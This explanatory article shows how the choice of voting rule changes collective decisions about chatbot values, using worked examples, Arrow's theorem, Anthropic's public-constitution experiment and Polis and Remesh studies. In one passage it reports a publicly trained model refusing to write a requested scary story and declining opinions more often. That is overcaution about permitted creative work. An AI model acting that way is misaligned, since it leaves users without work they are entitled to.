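# How the choice of aggregation rule changes collective decisions about AI values

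## How the same ballots can produce different winners

An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns many people's votes, rankings or ratings into one collective result. Any company that asks the public how an artificial intelligence should behave needs such a rule, just as an election does. Suppose a chatbot's developer has votes from a thousand people on what it should do when a user asks whether assisted dying is wrong. They disagree, but the chatbot needs a single policy, so the developer must decide how to count the votes. Social choice theorists have studied decisions of this sort since the eighteenth century, when Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet proposed rival ways of counting. A basic finding in the field is that two sensible rules can produce different results from the same votes.

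### Ballots, profiles and rules

A ballot is the form in which each person gives an opinion. A pick-one ballot records only a favourite, while a ranking ballot records an order from best to worst. Other ballots let people mark every option they would accept, grade each option, or divide a budget of points. A profile is the full set of ballots to which a rule applies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* formally defines a voting method as a function that assigns a group decision to every possible profile.

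The type of ballot limits how a developer can count the votes afterwards. A developer who collects rankings can still count only the favourites, since each ranking includes one, but a developer who collects only favourites can't reconstruct the rankings.

*Making Voting Equitable* (Malkevitch, 2022) cites Kenneth May's 1952 proof that majority rule is the only method for two options that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and never lets extra support harm an option. With three or more options, several rules are defensible. Under plurality, the option with the most first places wins. A two-option runoff keeps the two options with the most first places and elects the one that more voters prefer. Instant runoff removes the option with the fewest first places and passes its ballots to their next choice, repeating until one option wins. The Borda count gives an option one point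 for every option ranked below it on each ballot, and the highest total wins. A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in head-to-head majority votes. There may be no such option, so a rule that elects the Condorcet winner needs a fallback.

All of these rules use rankings. In approval voting, voters instead mark every option they accept, and the option with the most marks wins. Under quadratic voting, each person has a budget of credits, and casting *n* votes for one option uses *n* squared credits. A person with a hundred credits can cast ten votes for a single option or five votes for each of four. People can therefore express strong feeling, but each extra vote for the same option uses more credits than the last.

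Group-aware consensus (GAC) comes from Polis, an online platform where participants agree or disagree with short statements written by other participants. The software sorts people into opinion groups according to how they vote, estimates the rate of agreement with a statement in each group, and multiplies the rates together. A statement with 90% agreement in one group and 20% in the other scores 0.18. A statement with 50% agreement in both scores 0.25 and ranks higher, even if the group with 90% agreement is so large that the first statement has far more supporters in total.

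Some consultations need several winners, such as ten principles for a chatbot to follow. A proportional rule gives each sizeable like-minded group a share of the places that matches its size. If 60% of people approve one list of ten principles and the other 40% approve a different list, a proportional rule takes six from the larger group's list and four from the smaller group's. Choosing the ten most approved principles would give the larger group all ten.

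### Five policies and 55 voters

A chatbot that faces a contested moral question could follow one of five policies. It could decline to answer (A), give its own verdict (B), report what most people in the user's country think (C), set out the main arguments without a verdict (D), or set out the arguments and add a verdict only if the user asks for one (E). In this example, fifty-five people rank the policies, and they fall into six blocs.

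| People | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | A | D | E | C | B |
| 12 | B | E | D | C | A |
| 10 | C | B | E | D | A |
| 9 | D | C | E | B | A |
| 4 | E | B | D | C | A |
| 2 | E | C | D | B | A |

The policies are invented for this illustration, but the rankings are a standard classroom example, usually credited to Malkevitch, who taught at York College in New York. Malkevitch (1999), in *Who Should Win This Election*, gave his students a 55-voter election with five choices. Wallis (2014), in *The Mathematics of Elections and Voting*, used the rankings above with every bloc doubled, as the votes of 110 delegates at a party convention. These dates are consistent with crediting Malkevitch, but the example could be older than his course.

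Plurality elects A, with 18 first places to 12 for B, 10 for C, 9 for D and 6 for E. The other 37 people all put A last.

A two-option runoff keeps A and B. Everyone outside A's own bloc prefers B, which wins by 37 to 18.

Instant runoff eliminates one option at a time. E drops out first. Four of its six ballots pass to B and two to C, leaving A on 18, B on 16, C on 12 and D on 9. D drops out next, and all nine of its ballots pass to C, which now has 21. B is now last, and its 16 ballots all rank C above A, so C wins the final round by 37 to 18. The two-option runoff differs only in removing C, D and E at once, before C can receive any ballots from D or E.

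The Borda count and the Condorcet winner can both be calculated from a table of head-to-head votes. Each entry below is the number of people who prefer the row's policy to the column's.

| | over A | over B | over C | over D | over E | Borda total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 72 |
| B | 37 | – | 16 | 26 | 22 | 101 |
| C | 37 | 39 | – | 12 | 19 | 107 |
| D | 37 | 29 | 43 | – | 27 | 136 |
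| E | 37 | 33 | 36 | 28 | – | 134 |

A policy earns a Borda point each time a voter ranks it above another policy, so the sum of its row is its Borda total. D wins the Borda count with 136 points to E's 134. But E is the Condorcet winner because it beats each of its four rivals one-on-one, including D by 28 votes to 27. (The table in *Making Voting Equitable* gives 37 to 18 for E against D, which is a misprint; Wallis, with doubled ballots, has the correct 56 to 54.) The methods pick different winners because only the Borda count takes margins into account. D gets 43 votes against C while E gets 36, which gives D a seven-point advantage. This outweighs the five points by which D trails E in the other contests.

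Each of the five policies wins under one of the five rules. This is an example of rule disagreement, which occurs when two rules applied to the same profile give different results. Ranking the policies by first places gives the order A, B, C, D, E, and ranking them by head-to-head majorities gives the reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a smaller example, with 21 voters and three candidates, in which the plurality order is also the reverse of the majority order. Rule disagreement can persist in larger groups. If there were twenty copies of each ballot, the group would have 1,100 people and each rule would still produce the same winner as before.

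Few people would want a policy that two thirds of the group ranked last, but choosing between D and E is much harder. Supporters of Borda winners and Condorcet winners have argued for more than two centuries without settling the question. Other rules do not clearly resolve the choice, though some favour E. Coombs' method, which repeatedly removes the option with the most last places until some option has a majority, elects E, according to the American Mathematical Society's *Voting and Elections*. Wallis concludes from the example that whoever can choose the voting method may well determine the outcome. This applies especially to a developer who picks the rule after seeing the ballots.

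Developers who train a chatbot on human judgements use an aggregation rule even if they never think about voting. In the standard method, annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts those picks, and further training pushes the chatbot towards answers with high scores. When annotators disagree, the reward model still has to combine their judgements into a single score per answer. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, with unlimited comparisons and no restriction on the scores, the best-fitting reward model ranks answers in Borda order, which is the order of how likely a random annotator is to prefer each answer to a randomly drawn rival.

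For each pair of answers, many developers keep only the majority's choice and discard the split among annotators. According to Halpern and colleagues, this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by the number of head-to-head majorities they win. Suppose the 55 people were annotators and compared the five policies in every possible pair. Training on their individual picks would give D the highest score, while training on majority labels would give E the highest score. Discarding the split is still a choice of aggregation rule in practice, although the correspondence is only approximate because real reward models learn from few comparisons and have to generalise across prompts.

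### Arrow's theorem

Borda, Condorcet and their successors examined the properties of particular rules. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow instead began with general conditions that a good rule might have to meet, and asked which rules meet them. Social choice theorists call a condition of this kind, stated without reference to a particular result, an axiom.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the modern version of the theorem, which has five conditions. The rule must handle every possible combination of individual rankings. It must always order the options, allowing ties but not cycles. If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the collective ordering must agree. There must be no dictator, a person whose strict preferences always become the group's. The collective order of any two options must depend only on how people order those two, a condition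 called "independence of irrelevant alternatives". Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when there are more than two options.

Head-to-head majority voting fails because it can produce cycles. If one person ranks three options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and another C, A, B, then A beats B by two votes to one, B beats C, and C beats A. The Borda count never produces a cycle but violates independence, as a small change to the 55 ballots shows. If three of the nine people who rank D, C, E, B, A move C below E, then E gains three points, reaches 137 and overtakes D, even though all 55 people still rank D and E in the same order as before.

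Arrow's theorem concerns rules that must handle every possible profile, and it does not imply that any particular profile will cause problems. Majorities in the 55-voter profile rank the five policies E, D, C, B, A without a cycle, yet the rules still disagree. Disagreement between rules is a different phenomenon from the one Arrow discovered, although writers often mention the two together.

Arrow's theorem also doesn't rule out good methods in restricted settings, or methods that use more information. If people judge the options along one line, such as cost or position from left to right, and each likes an option less the further it is from their ideal point, then majority voting with an odd number of voters always produces an ordering. A rule can also give up independence and use each option's position in the rankings, as the Borda count does. Or it can use grades or measures of how strongly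 people feel, which Arrow left out because he thought nobody could meaningfully compare the strength of different people's preferences.

Scholars still dispute what the theorem means for democracy. The political scientist William Riker and his followers concluded that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea. Critics reply that nobody should demand all five conditions, and their strongest objection is to independence. Gerry Mackie gives the example of the American presidential election of 2000. Independence would require the collective comparison of George W. Bush and Al Gore to ignore what voters thought of Ralph Nader, even though he was a relevant candidate on the ballot. Iain McLean counters that rules without independence invite people to misreport their preferences, for instance by ranking a strong rival last on a Borda ballot. Both points can be right, in which case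 there are drawbacks whether or not a rule satisfies independence. Arrow called his conditions "value judgments" and recognised that a rule sometimes should not satisfy all of them.

Even a consistent set of axioms may not identify a single rule. Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) observe in *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* that many rules may satisfy the chosen axioms, which makes choosing among them "somewhat arbitrary" and raises the question of how far reasoning alone can settle the choice.

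### Evidence that isolates the rule

Researchers can use three methods to test whether the rule matters, and the results mean different things. They can recount existing ballots under a second rule, changing nothing else. They can ask the same people to fill in a different type of ballot. Or they can assign different people to different rules, preferably at random, and compare what the groups decide.

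Only counting the same ballots again under a different rule isolates the rule's effect. If the winner changes, the rule is the cause, because the people, their opinions and their ballots are the same. Brams and Fishburn explain in *Voting Procedures* why results from other designs are harder to interpret. In practice, they write, a voting procedure consists of both the responses on the ballots and the way officials tally them, and voters can strategically misrepresent their preferences in those responses. A new procedure can change both the responses and the tallying.

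Approval voting illustrates the problem, because the 55 rankings do not show how many policies each person finds acceptable. If everyone approved their top two, D would win with 27 approvals to B's 26. If everyone approved their top three, E would win with all 55. A researcher who gave these people an approval ballot after the ranking ballot might see the winner change from D to E, but could not attribute the change to the counting rule alone. Unlike the ranking ballot, the approval ballot requires people to decide which policies are acceptable, and some might also have changed their minds between ballots.

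Assigning different people to different rules introduces chance differences between the groups. Two random halves of the same public, both using plurality, will seldom produce identical totals, and in a close vote they may elect different options. Large groups reduce this noise, and random assignment keeps it from systematically favouring one rule. The design also lets researchers observe how people behave when they know which rule is in force, and whether they find it fair or confusing, which they cannot learn by recounting the same ballots under different rules.

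A recount measures what a rule does to a fixed set of ballots, and its main limitation is that people might have voted differently under that rule. A plurality count of the 55 rankings assumes that everyone would have voted for their first choice. But the ten people who put C first prefer B to A, so if they expected C to lose, they could vote for B instead, and B would beat A by 22 to 18. The economists Levin and Nalebuff note that different rules may also change how candidates campaign. Chatbot policies do not campaign, but the people who draft the options for a public consultation can word them to attract first choices or to avoid last places.

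The 55-voter example is hypothetical. Its inventor could choose any six of the 120 possible rankings, and any number of voters for each, to make the rules pick different winners. One such case is enough to refute the idea that reasonable rules always agree, but it doesn't show how often they disagree. The result also depends on a single ballot. If one of the twelve people who rank B, E, D, C, A put D above E instead, D would beat E by 28 to 27. D would then be both the Borda winner and the Condorcet winner, and only four different winners would remain.

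Estimating how often voting rules pick different winners requires either a model of how opinions arise or many real ballots. *Exploiting Polyhedral Symmetries in Social Choice* (2011) assumes three candidates and a very large electorate, with every division of the voters among the six possible rankings equally likely. Under this model, when a Condorcet winner exists, plurality elects it about 88% of the time (119/135). Real opinions do not follow that distribution, so the figure indicates only that disagreement can be uncommon, even for a rule as crude as plurality. *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) notes that instant runoff and a two-option runoff rarely elect different candidates in real elections. They did in the Oakland election, where the difference resulted from a handful of ballots for write-in candidates.

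## The public constitution written by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project

In 2023 Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, asked about a thousand Americans to choose rules for a chatbot and then trained a language model on the result. Its partner was the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which works on public input into AI. CIP believes this may have been one of the first times that members of the public, as a group, deliberately steered the behaviour of a large language model. The organisers released the anonymised votes and explained most of their choices, so readers can follow the aggregation rule from the votes to the finished model.

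The project used Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method for training a model on a written list of principles, called a constitution. A grader model reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle. These picks replace some of those that human annotators make in the standard method. Anthropic's employees wrote the constitution Claude used at the time. For one experimental model, the project replaced it with principles from the public.

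### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes each stage. A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and geography. All of them had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. The organisers added this condition because, without it, people in the pilots had submitted off-topic or spammy statements.

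Participants used a modified version of Polis. They voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass/unsure" on statements about how the AI should behave, and after 30 votes they could add statements of their own. The organisers wrote 21 seed statements so that the first arrivals had something to vote on. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 votes each. (Huang and colleagues give an average of 34 per person, which is in fact the number of votes per submitted statement.)

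CIP's moderators removed three quarters of the submitted statements, leaving 275, before any aggregation rule was applied. They cut duplicates, nonsense, hateful material and anything irrelevant or technically infeasible, such as a demand that the AI report illegal activity. Many of the removed ideas remained in other people's wording, but the moderators still had substantial influence over the list.

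The organisers then ranked the 275 statements by group-aware consensus (GAC), the product of the opinion groups' agreement rates. Anthropic's own constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, and they wanted the public one to be about as dense because they did not know how well training would work with a very different text. Two people independently broke the public statements into ideas, and the team took statements from the top of the ranking until it had 95 ideas. The last statement included had a GAC of about 0.723, above the median of 0.70 for all 275, so fewer than half were included.

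Three people then merged statements that made the same point. For example, they reduced six statements about avoiding harm to three. The team then reworded each statement as an instruction to the grader, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) lists the resulting 75 principles alongside the 58 in the company's own constitution.

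### How Polis calculates the score

Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) explain in *Polis* how the software finds the opinion groups, which it must do before it can calculate GAC. It builds a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement, and enters 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. Most people see only some of the statements, so it fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It leaves out anyone with fewer than seven votes.

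Principal components analysis then reduces the table to a flat map. It finds the two directions along which people's votes differ most and gives each person a position on both, so people who vote alike end up close together. A second algorithm, k-means, divides the map into clusters, placing each person in the cluster whose centre is nearest. The software tries every number of clusters from two to five and keeps the number that best separates the clusters. Anthropic's participants fell into two groups.

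For a statement *s* and a group *g*, Polis estimates the agreement rate as

P(agree | *g*, *s*) = (agree votes in *g* + 1) / (all votes in *g* + 2)

and the score is the product over all the groups:

GAC(*s*) = P(agree | group 1, *s*) × P(agree | group 2, *s*) × …

Because of the added 1 and 2, the estimate for every statement starts at one half and changes as people vote. If 45 of 50 voters in a group agree, the estimate is 46/52, or 88%. If 9 of 10 agree, it is 10/12, or 83%. A pass counts as a vote, so an unsure participant lowers the estimate as much as an opponent does.

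The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, which uses a slightly different name for the score, says the score should let even one small group block a statement that all the others support. The formula does not weight groups by size. Anthropic's two groups had 708 and 386 members, so if both agreed at the same rate, one person changing sides in the smaller group would move the score almost twice as far as one in the larger.

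Those two numbers add up to 1,094, not 1,002. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a blog post that preceded the paper, notes that its picture of the groups shows the data before the team removed invalid participants, which probably explains the extra 92 people.

### Comparing GAC with a simple agreement share

The obvious alternative to GAC is to rank statements by the share of voters who agree, regardless of group. Polis already does this elsewhere. According to *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2022), its primary way of aggregating opinions amounts to approval voting, with each statement scored on the votes of the people who saw it.

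The two statements below are invented, but the group sizes and the cut-off are Anthropic's. In this simplified example, everyone votes on both statements, and the small correction for missing votes is left out.

| | Group A (708) | Group B (386) | Overall agreement | GAC | At a cut-off of 0.723 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement X | 95% | 70% | 86.2% | 0.665 | out |
| Statement Y | 86% | 85% | 85.6% | 0.731 | in |

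X has more supporters than Y, but only Y gets into the constitution. If there were room for only one, selecting by simple agreement share would put X in instead. Whether this rule disagreement is a fault depends on what the constitution is for. A developer who wants principles that every large camp can accept has a reason to prefer Y, because three in ten members of group B do not support X.

The same group sizes limit how far the two rules can diverge. If everyone in group A agrees with a statement, it needs 72.3% of group B to reach the cut-off, which makes 90.2% agreement overall. Every statement with more overall agreement than that passes. If everyone in group B agrees instead, the statement needs 72.3% of group A, or 82.1% overall, and every statement with less than that fails. So if both rules keep the same number of statements, they can disagree only about those with roughly 82% to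 90% agreement.

The number of groups also affects the scores. A statement with 85% agreement in each of two groups scores 0.7225, right at the cut-off. With three groups at 85% each, it would score 0.614 and fail. The organisers would have lowered the cut-off, since they were filling 95 places and multiplying by another group's agreement lowers every score. A third group can also change the order. Suppose k-means had split group A into equal halves, with 95% agreement on X in both halves but 98% and 74% on Y. X would then score 0.632 and Y 0.616, so X would overtake Y without anyone changing a vote. The Computational Democracy Project itself warns that the score can vary significantly with the choice of groups.

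In *The Structure of Bridging*, Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) tested GAC on approval ballots from the 2007 French presidential election. François Bayrou, a centrist whom 47% of the voters approved, came 11th out of 12 candidates because of how the algorithm had divided the electorate. Blair and colleagues propose scores that average over many possible divisions, which offer another way of selecting Polis statements.

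### The statements that missed the cut

Huang and colleagues give six examples of statements left out of the constitution. Four had low overall agreement: that AI should not be trained with the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion, that it should not give advice, that it should be an ordained minister, and that it should have emotion. These four would almost certainly also fail under a rule that selected statements simply by the share of participants who agreed with them.

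The other two failed because the opinion groups disagreed about them. One was that the AI should put the collective or common good above individual preferences or rights, and the other was that it should put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare. Both were among the organisers' seed statements. They are the natural candidates for a different result, but the paper does not give their vote shares, so we cannot tell from it whether either would have got in. Each would have needed at least 82% overall agreement. If the same people voted on both, at least 64% of them would have had to agree with two opposite priorities for both statements to get in. It is unlikely that both would have done so, and quite possible that neither would.

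Huang and colleagues report low conflict as one of their main findings, and it is also the best reason to think the choice of rule made little difference. They measured conflict with a polarisation index, which is 1 minus the gap between the share who agree and the share who disagree. It is 1 for an even split and 0 when everyone is on the same side. The median was 0.25, equivalent to a split of about 87% to 13% if nobody passes.

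Every statement that a simple agreement share would have added or removed had the support of more than four fifths of the voters, so neither rule could have put an unpopular principle into the constitution. But even with low polarisation, the two rules might have differed on more than a few statements. The median GAC of 0.70 corresponds to about 84% agreement in each group, which is within the range where the rules can disagree. Many statements probably had similar levels of support, so small differences in scoring could change which ones got in.

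The index also does not reflect the kind of division that GAC penalises, because it is calculated without regard to the groups. In the invented example, if nobody passes, statement X has an index of 0.28 and statement Y has 0.29. X therefore counts as slightly less polarising, although its support differs by 25 points between the groups and Y's differs by only one point.

Chance also affected which statements got in. If all the votes went to the 275 surviving statements, each received about 139 on average, perhaps 90 from the larger group and 49 from the smaller. The standard error of a score near the cut-off would then be around 0.05, about twice the 0.023 gap between the cut-off and the median. Some statements that just missed might have got in if Polis had shown them to different participants. Chance would also affect selection by a simple agreement share, but less.

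There is some evidence that missing votes are especially harmful to GAC. Blair and colleagues took complete French ballots, deleted votes and checked how well each score recovered its original ranking. GAC deteriorated noticeably once fewer than half of the votes remained. When they imitated the way Polis chooses which statements to show, and kept only a small share of the votes, the new ranking tended to run opposite to the original. In Anthropic's consultation, participants voted on about 14% of the possible combinations of person and statement, which came to 38 votes each. The French ballots had only 12 or 16 candidates, so a voter who kept 14% of a ballot had about two votes left. Anthropic's participants therefore provided much more data for the clustering. The experiment is a good reason to check the Anthropic result, but it does not show that the result is unreliable.

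Recounting the released votes under a different aggregation rule would answer most of these questions by showing how many of the selected statements change, but nobody appears to have published such a recount.

### What the trained models can show

Anthropic trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The Public model used the 75 public principles, and the Standard model used the 58 that the company had written. The training data, settings and random seed were the same.

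The models were very similar in ability. The Public model scored 72.3% on a broad test of knowledge and 85.6% on school mathematics, and the Standard model scored 72.4% and 85.2%. Human raters found them about equally helpful. The Standard model scored 22 points higher for harmlessness on the Elo scale, which is also used to rate chess players, a gap that Huang and colleagues call only just statistically significant. The Public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, and the drop was especially large for disability, which has its own principle in the public constitution. Its answers to opinion surveys were two to three percentage points less similar than the Standard model's to those of Americans of every political leaning, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often.

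Individual conversations show larger differences. When someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, the Public model explained why it was not, while the Standard model replied that it had no view on controversial claims. When someone asked for a very scary story about death, the Standard model wrote one and the Public model declined. Huang and colleagues link the refusal to principle 52, "Choose the response that is least scary." These are single examples that the researchers picked to show differences, but they suggest that one principle may visibly change a model's answers. If so, it matters which statements narrowly qualify for the constitution.

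None of this tests the aggregation rule. The two constitutions had different authors and styles, and only about half of their concepts overlapped. Only the public one was based on votes, which were aggregated with GAC, so the comparison shows what happens when a company replaces its own principles with the public's. To test the rule, Anthropic would have had to train a third model on principles chosen from the same votes by a simple agreement share. Any differences between that model and the GAC model would probably have been hard to measure, because their constitutions would have shared far more concepts than the original two, which already led to similar scores on most tests.

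### When principles conflict

The constitution's 75 principles can favour different answers, so applying them requires a second aggregation rule, which the public's votes do not determine. For example, if a user requests a scary story, "most creative" and "as helpful to the user as possible" favour writing it, while "least scary" favours declining. Under a majority rule that counts each principle equally, the model writes the story, by two to one. Under a rule that gives priority to avoiding frightening content, it declines.

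May's theorem supports majority rule for a choice between two answers, but one of its conditions is that the rule treats all voters alike. Here the voters are principles, and few people would want "most friendly" to count for as much as the principle against harming users. Equal treatment also makes the result depend on how the organisers merged the statements, since an idea that survives as three principles has three votes. Anthropic considered keeping the duplicates, which in some sense would have preserved majority opinion better, and says it is not sure it made the right trade-off.

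Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they chose each principle independently, gave none extra weight, and left the trade-offs to the model. A principle with a GAC of 0.96 therefore had no more official weight than one that barely reached 0.723.

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, measured how much the second aggregation can matter. They worked in the opposite direction from Anthropic, starting with people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers and using language models to propose principles that would explain those choices. For each new pair, a model then recorded whether each principle favoured the first answer, favoured the second or did not apply. The researchers kept the principles fixed and compared several ways of reaching a final decision. Majority vote picks the answer that more principles favour. Priority vote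 follows the applicable principle that best predicted people's choices in earlier data. In a third method, a language model acting as judge reads all the principles and both answers, then picks an answer itself.

The table gives the share of new pairs on which two methods chose the same answer, averaged over three datasets and six sets of models. The researchers produced the refined principles in an extra step, discarding weak principles and having a model rewrite vague ones.

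| Methods compared | Original principles | Refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| Model as judge and majority vote | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Model as judge and priority vote | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| Majority vote and priority vote | 83.4% | 85.7% |

Clifford and colleagues emphasise the first row, where the methods disagree on about a quarter of the pairs. This is a large gap, since two methods that chose between the answers at random would disagree on only half. But it has several causes. The judge reads the principles afresh instead of using the recorded verdicts, so it may interpret them differently and can bring in its own standards. Language models are also inconsistent. When the same model applied the same principle to the same pair twice, and found it relevant both times, it favoured the same answer only about 80% of the time.

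The last row gives a better estimate of the effect of the aggregation rule alone, because majority vote and priority vote use exactly the same verdicts. The two rules still disagree on a substantial share of pairs, about one in six with the original principles and one in seven with the refined ones.

Majority vote and priority vote often disagreed with each other but predicted people's choices almost equally well, so accuracy offers little help in choosing between them. With the original principles, majority vote matched people's actual choices 60.7% of the time, priority vote 60.1%, and the judge 64.5%. After the principles were refined, the judge scored 65.5% and majority vote 64.6%, a gap well within the margin of error. Some of the judge's original advantage may therefore have come from filling in what vague principles left out.

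These percentages do not carry over directly to Anthropic's constitution, whose principles came from the public and were used to train a model rather than to explain existing choices. But the improvement after refinement suggests that vague principles leave more to the judgment of whoever applies them. The public constitution has several, such as instructions to choose the response that "has the most good qualities", is "most worthwhile" or is "most acceptable". Almost everyone can agree with such statements, which helps them achieve a high GAC, but they give very little guidance when other principles conflict.

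The two seed statements about liberty and the common good would have given the model more guidance, because each specified which of two values should come first. Both were excluded because the opinion groups disagreed about the answer. A rule based on the overall share of people who agreed might well have excluded them too. Any rule that keeps only the most widely accepted statements will tend to exclude those that rank values against each other, leaving the model to do the ranking. Huang and colleagues write that choosing such trade-offs in practice "will need much more human input and care."

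## Choosing statements to represent a crowd on Polis and Remesh

When organisers of a consultation have to produce a list of statements, they can score each statement separately or score the list as a whole. Approval scores statements separately and selects those with the most total agreement. Bridging, as in Polis's group-aware consensus (GAC), also scores them separately, but favours those with support across groups that usually disagree. Proportional rules score the whole list, so that one majority cannot fill every place.

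### Three lists from a 51–49 split

*Representation with Incomplete Votes* illustrates the weakness of approval with a crowd in which 51% of people agree with one set of comments and 49% agree with another. Approval lists only comments from the first set. The example below applies that split to 100 people and a ten-place list, and adds ten invented compromise statements. The same 40 people accept all ten statements.

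| Statements available | Larger bloc (51) | Smaller bloc (49) | Total agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten from the larger bloc | 51 | 0 | 51 |
| Ten from the smaller bloc | 0 | 49 | 49 |
| Ten compromises | 20 | 20 | 40 |

Approval fills the list with the larger bloc's statements, and 49 people agree with none of them. A bridging rule that scores each statement by the lower of its agreement rates in the two blocs picks the ten compromises, which have 39% support in one bloc and 41% in the other. Under that rule, 60 people agree with nothing on the list, 11 more than under approval. A proportional rule takes five statements from each bloc, so everyone agrees with at least half the list.

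Proportional approval voting (PAV) is a widely studied rule of this kind. It chooses the list with the highest score on

PAV = (1/*n*) × the sum over all *n* people of (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*m*)

where *m* is the number of listed statements that a person agrees with. A person who agrees with none adds nothing. The first statement someone agrees with adds a full point, the second adds half a point, and so on, so a bloc that already has several places gains less from the next one. Suppose each bloc in the example has four places, and leave out the division by *n*. A fifth statement for the larger bloc adds 51/5 = 10.2 points. For the last place, a sixth statement from the larger bloc would add 8.5 points, a compromise about 7.3, and a fifth statement from the smaller bloc 9.8.

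Social choice theorists have also written axioms for fair lists. The basic one, justified representation, applies to any group that is large enough to fill one place (here, ten people) and agrees on at least one statement. It requires that at least one member of the group agree with something on the list. This is a weak condition, because a list with nine statements from the larger bloc and one from the smaller would satisfy it. A stronger version, extended justified representation, requires more for larger groups. If a group is large enough to fill four places and agrees on four statements, at least one member must agree with at least four statements on the list. The nine-to-one list fails that test, while lists split five to five or six to four pass.

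Bridging can select views that almost nobody holds. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) describes an extreme case in which 100 Democrats all agree on one set of views, 100 Republicans all agree on another, and one Democrat and one Republican share a couple of views. Those shared views would count as bridging and so as "representative" of all 200 people. GAC would avoid this particular result because its correction for small numbers never sets a group's agreement to exactly zero.

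A summary of public opinion can include five statements from each side even if they contradict each other. Contradictions are a bigger problem in a chatbot's constitution, which is a reason to prefer bridging there.

### A comparison on Remesh data

Remesh is a commercial platform similar to Polis. Participants answer an open question in their own words and vote on a few of the other answers. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) recounts the same Remesh votes under several rules. The data came from representative US samples of about 300 people, who discussed the right to protest.

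Four of the six questions had 303 to 307 participants each. The other two, about people's experience of protests and their reasons for not attending any, had 105 and 201. Those numbers add up to 306, so Remesh probably split one sample by whether people had ever protested.

Hafid and colleagues sorted the questions by how well five randomly chosen answers represented the participants. They called a question consensual if fewer than 5% of people approved none of the five answers, and controversial if more than 20% approved none. Four questions were consensual, including one on what makes a protest inappropriate. The two controversial questions asked what makes a protest appropriate and how people's own experience of protests had influenced their view of the right to assemble.

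The comparison included these rules:

- Approval, which the paper calls "engagement", takes the answers with the most approvals.
- Bridging ranks answers by their lowest approval rate in any of five political groups, from very liberal to very conservative.
- The diversity rule measures the distance between two answers as the share of people who voted differently on them. It then picks answers so that every unselected one is as close as possible to something on the list.
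- Three proportional rules build the list step by step. The simplest repeatedly adds the answer with the most support among people who do not yet have one, until no answer would satisfy a large enough group, and fills the remaining places at random. The balanced version matches each answer with an equal share of the participants. The third, which Hafid and colleagues designed, also tries to avoid near-duplicates.

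They also tested random selection and ChatGPT, but left ChatGPT out of the main results because it sometimes returned fewer answers than they asked for.

| Measure | Controversial questions | Consensual questions |
|---|---|---|
| People who approve nothing on the list | Fewest under proportional rules when the list is short; approval does no better than random selection, or worse | Fewer under every rule, with the biggest improvements for diversity and bridging |
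| Best answer's approval in its least favourable group | Highest under bridging; proportional rules are close to approval | Same pattern |
| Distance from the list to the most neglected answer | Usually smallest under diversity and largest under approval | The two balanced rules do worse than bridging on longer lists |
| Near-duplicates on the list | Fewest under diversity, then the new proportional rule, when the list is short | Increase quickly under every rule |

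Approval performed poorly on controversial questions because the most popular answers tend to share the same supporters, so the second and third answers satisfy few additional people. The proportional rules had their clearest advantage on lists of two or three answers. On somewhat longer lists, the diversity rule sometimes left out fewer people than two of the proportional rules did, although it is not designed to be proportional.

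These results suggest that the rule matters more when opinion is divided, but the way Hafid and colleagues sorted the questions partly guarantees this. If five random answers leave out fewer than 5% of people, no rule for choosing five answers can improve on random selection by more than five percentage points. On a controversial question, a rule could improve on it by more than 20 points. The study had only two controversial questions, one of them with 105 participants, so it indicates the direction of the differences better than their usual size.

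The near-duplicate results are harder to interpret because the paper's threshold is a distance of 0.8. Taken literally, that would make two answers near-duplicates even if 80% of people voted differently on them.

Hafid and colleagues repeated most of the analysis on data from the Habermas Machine, a system that Google DeepMind tested with British participants. The 174 groups each had five people, and everyone had voted on all five opinions in their group, so no votes were missing. The main pattern held, except that approval did best when the list had only one place. This exception follows from the measure, although Hafid and colleagues call it unexpected. When only one opinion is chosen, the most approved one always leaves the fewest people without an opinion they approve.

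### Tests on Polis data

*Representation with Incomplete Votes* tested lists of five, seven and ten statements on data from 13 Polis consultations. In 38% of cases, the approval list failed a test that is sufficient but not necessary for extended justified representation, so some of those lists may still have satisfied the axiom. Checking the axiom directly would have taken too much computation.

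The 38% also applies only to the more contested statements. The researchers removed every comment with more than 60% approval because most of the consultations had several comments that nearly everyone approved, which made proportionality trivial to achieve. An organiser who kept the popular comments would probably see approval fail less often. This filter would have removed most of the statements in Anthropic's consultation, where the typical statement had far more than 60% agreement.

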